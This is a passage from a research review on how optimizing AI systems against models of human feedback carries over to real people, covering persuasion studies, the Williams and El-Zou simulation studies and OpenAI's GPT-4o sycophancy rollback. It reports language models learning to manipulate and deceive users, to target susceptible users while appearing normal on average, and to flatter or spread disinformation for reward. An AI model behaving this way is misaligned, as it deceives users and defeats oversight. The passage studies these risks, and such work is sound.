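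In the second game, players had to press a key for one kind of symbol but not for another, and the adversary chose the order of the symbols. Its sequences increased errors by about a quarter compared with random ones. In the third game, players invested money with the adversary, which decided how much to return. One adversary learned to maximize its own earnings and another to equalize earnings between the two sides, and both did well against real people.

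As in preference training, the researchers trained a model on a fixed set of human choices and reused it throughout optimization. The result shows that a learned model of human behaviour can be accurate enough for optimization against it to work on real people. But a player has only two options in the first two games, and there are far fewer possible strategies than things a chatbot might write. There are also fewer unusual situations in which the model of the player could be wrong.

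*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to images, calculated to make machine-learning models misclassify them, also alter how people classify those images, though they affect people far less than machines. The optimization therefore found a weakness that people share, along with others specific to the machines.

### Simulated users and simulated audiences

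Two studies often cited as evidence of manipulation did not measure any effect on real people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on ratings from users simulated by another language model, in settings such as therapy-like conversations and booking help. The trained models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive when that earned better ratings.

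In some runs, only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible to manipulation. The policies learned to recognize these users from the conversation and manipulated them while treating the others well, so average behaviour looked almost normal. Adding safety training and using another model to filter out harmful examples helped in some settings but made the manipulation subtler in others.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to compete for simulated audiences. In the sales task, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%. In simulated elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On simulated social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%.

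Both studies show what optimization does to a policy when its audience rewards deception, but they don't show that real people would reward it as much. The simulated users in the first study were susceptible because the researchers had described them that way. A simulated shopper might ignore an exaggerated claim that a real one would believe, or believe one that a real shopper would ignore. In the second case, the policy would be exploiting a flaw in the simulation, and it would become more dishonest without becoming more effective with real shoppers. Hackenburg and colleagues' results give some reason to expect this, since false claims did not make their models more persuasive with real people.

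### Feedback from millions of users

Developers with popular products can collect enormous numbers of ratings from real users. OpenAI did so for an update to GPT-4o, which it released on April 25, 2025 and began to withdraw three days later because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. It explained the episode in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) and, at greater length, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

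The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It noted that user ratings can favour agreeable responses. Before the release, the model had done well in automated evaluations and in trials with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

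This failure was largely judge error, because the ratings rewarded flattery. A shortage of labels can't explain it, since the ratings came from real users and the trials suggest that the update did increase their approval. The problem became obvious only when many more people used the model and saw the same flattery repeatedly. A person may like one flattering answer and still dislike a chatbot that flatters all the time, but a rating of a single response records only the first reaction.

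The episode is weaker evidence about optimization because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not publish the number of ratings, the amount of training or the KL divergence. It also did not measure whether users came to believe anything false.

Hackenburg and colleagues also directly compared versions of GPT-4o from August 2024 and March 2025, which they treated as equal in scale and different only in OpenAI's post-training. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, and the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. This gain in persuading real people was larger than any average gain from the researchers' own reward model. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed what it changed, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the difference came from human feedback.

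### People differ and their answers are noisy

The case against strong transfer is that there is no single human judge to optimize against. People want different things, and the same person may answer differently on another day. A reward model averages over these differences, so a policy trained against it may become very good at pleasing an average judge who doesn't exist. Wen and colleagues add that misleading people is harder than exploiting the reward model, because a policy receives the reward model's scores directly but never receives the judgments of the people it will later meet.

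Noise is the easiest part of this to answer, because averaging reduces it. Suppose opinion changes have a standard deviation of 20 points for reasons unrelated to what the system wrote. A technique that adds 1 point can't be detected in a single conversation. But if half of 56,283 conversations use it, the standard error of the difference between the two halves is only 0.17 points, and the effect is easy to detect. Rare techniques are harder to detect. If only 1% of conversations use the technique, the standard error is about 0.85 points, and a reward model could easily miss the effect or learn one that isn't there.

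Differences between people reduce the gain from optimization but can leave most of it. Suppose half of the variance in each person's approval comes from qualities that everyone values and half from personal taste, and a reward model that perfectly predicts only the shared half picks the best of 1,000 responses. In the normal model, the average person's approval rises by 3.24 × √0.5, or 2.29, compared with 3.24 for a perfect model of that person. A randomly chosen person would still prefer the selected response to an ordinary one about 97% of the time. If only a tenth of the variance were shared, the gain would fall to 1.02.

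The experiments with real people suggest that the shared part is large enough to matter. Wen and colleagues checked whether a few gullible evaluators had produced their result, and found that error rates rose for 71% of evaluators with the first reading reward, 76% with the second and 90% in programming. The misled evaluators were also different people from those who supplied the labels. Some of the reading labels came from visitors to a public website, and the policy trained on them misled hired evaluators on a task those visitors had never seen.

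Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether information about the individual makes a model more persuasive. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. Some reward models also received details such as age, education and political party. Across all methods, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and it never added more than 1 point. This kind of information would therefore add little to a model of the average listener. Months of conversation with the same person might reveal much more, but the researchers didn't test that.

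A policy can also adapt to an individual during the interaction. The adversaries that Dezfouli and colleagues trained adjusted to each player's choices as the game went on, although the underlying model had learned from other people. Williams and colleagues found that language models can also adapt to individual users, but only with simulated users.

An average effect doesn't show which people were affected. In an online discussion of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, one reader asked whether the training had only made the AI more persuasive to people who were already ready to be persuaded. An average gain of 2.32 points could mean a gain of 2.32 points for everyone, or 11.6 points for a fifth of the participants and none for the rest. The second case might be more worrying, even though the optimization would not have transferred to most people.

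The participants may also differ from the wider public. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited an unrepresentative sample online, though weighting the results to match the UK population by age, sex and education made no important difference. A harder problem is that participants were paid. The researchers doubt that people would often choose to spend nine minutes debating politics with a chatbot, and that reluctance would limit the effect of any reward model, however good.

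This evidence does not resolve the objection for very strong optimization. The reward model for persuasion chose among at most 20 replies. The psychological theories that Hackenburg and colleagues cite suggest that persuasion may have firm limits, and the vision experiments show that much of an effect on a model can fail to carry over to people. With summaries, human approval eventually fell as optimization continued. Persuasion might also rise and then fall, but no one in these studies optimized a persuasive system far enough to find out.

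### Labels and optimization varied together

The studies used very different amounts of human data, as the table shows, but they also differ in almost everything else, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the number of labels.

| Study | Human data behind the score | How the system was optimized | Effect measured on real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, reading | 8,525 judgments or 38,716 comparisons | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
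| Wen and colleagues, programming | A pilot study, no preference labels | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | 56,283 conversations | Best of 12 or 20 at each turn | Yes |
| Dezfouli and colleagues | Recorded choices in three games | Reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Williams and colleagues | None, simulated ratings | Training on the ratings | No |
| El and Zou | None, simulated audiences | Training on the audiences' responses | No |
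| OpenAI | Ratings from ChatGPT users | Reinforcement learning | Only ratings and small trials |

None of these studies varied the number of labels and the amount of optimization separately and then measured the effect on real people. Hackenburg and colleagues used both 12 and 20 candidates, but with different sets of models. Stiennon and colleagues varied only the amount of optimization and kept the labels fixed.

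The full experiment would be expensive but possible. Researchers could fit reward models to 500, 5,000 and 50,000 of the existing persuasion conversations and use each to choose among 4, 20 and 100 replies, which makes nine conditions. With a standard deviation of 20 points, they would need about 6,300 participants per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two conditions. The experiment would therefore need more than 56,000 people, roughly the number of conversations used to fit the original reward model.
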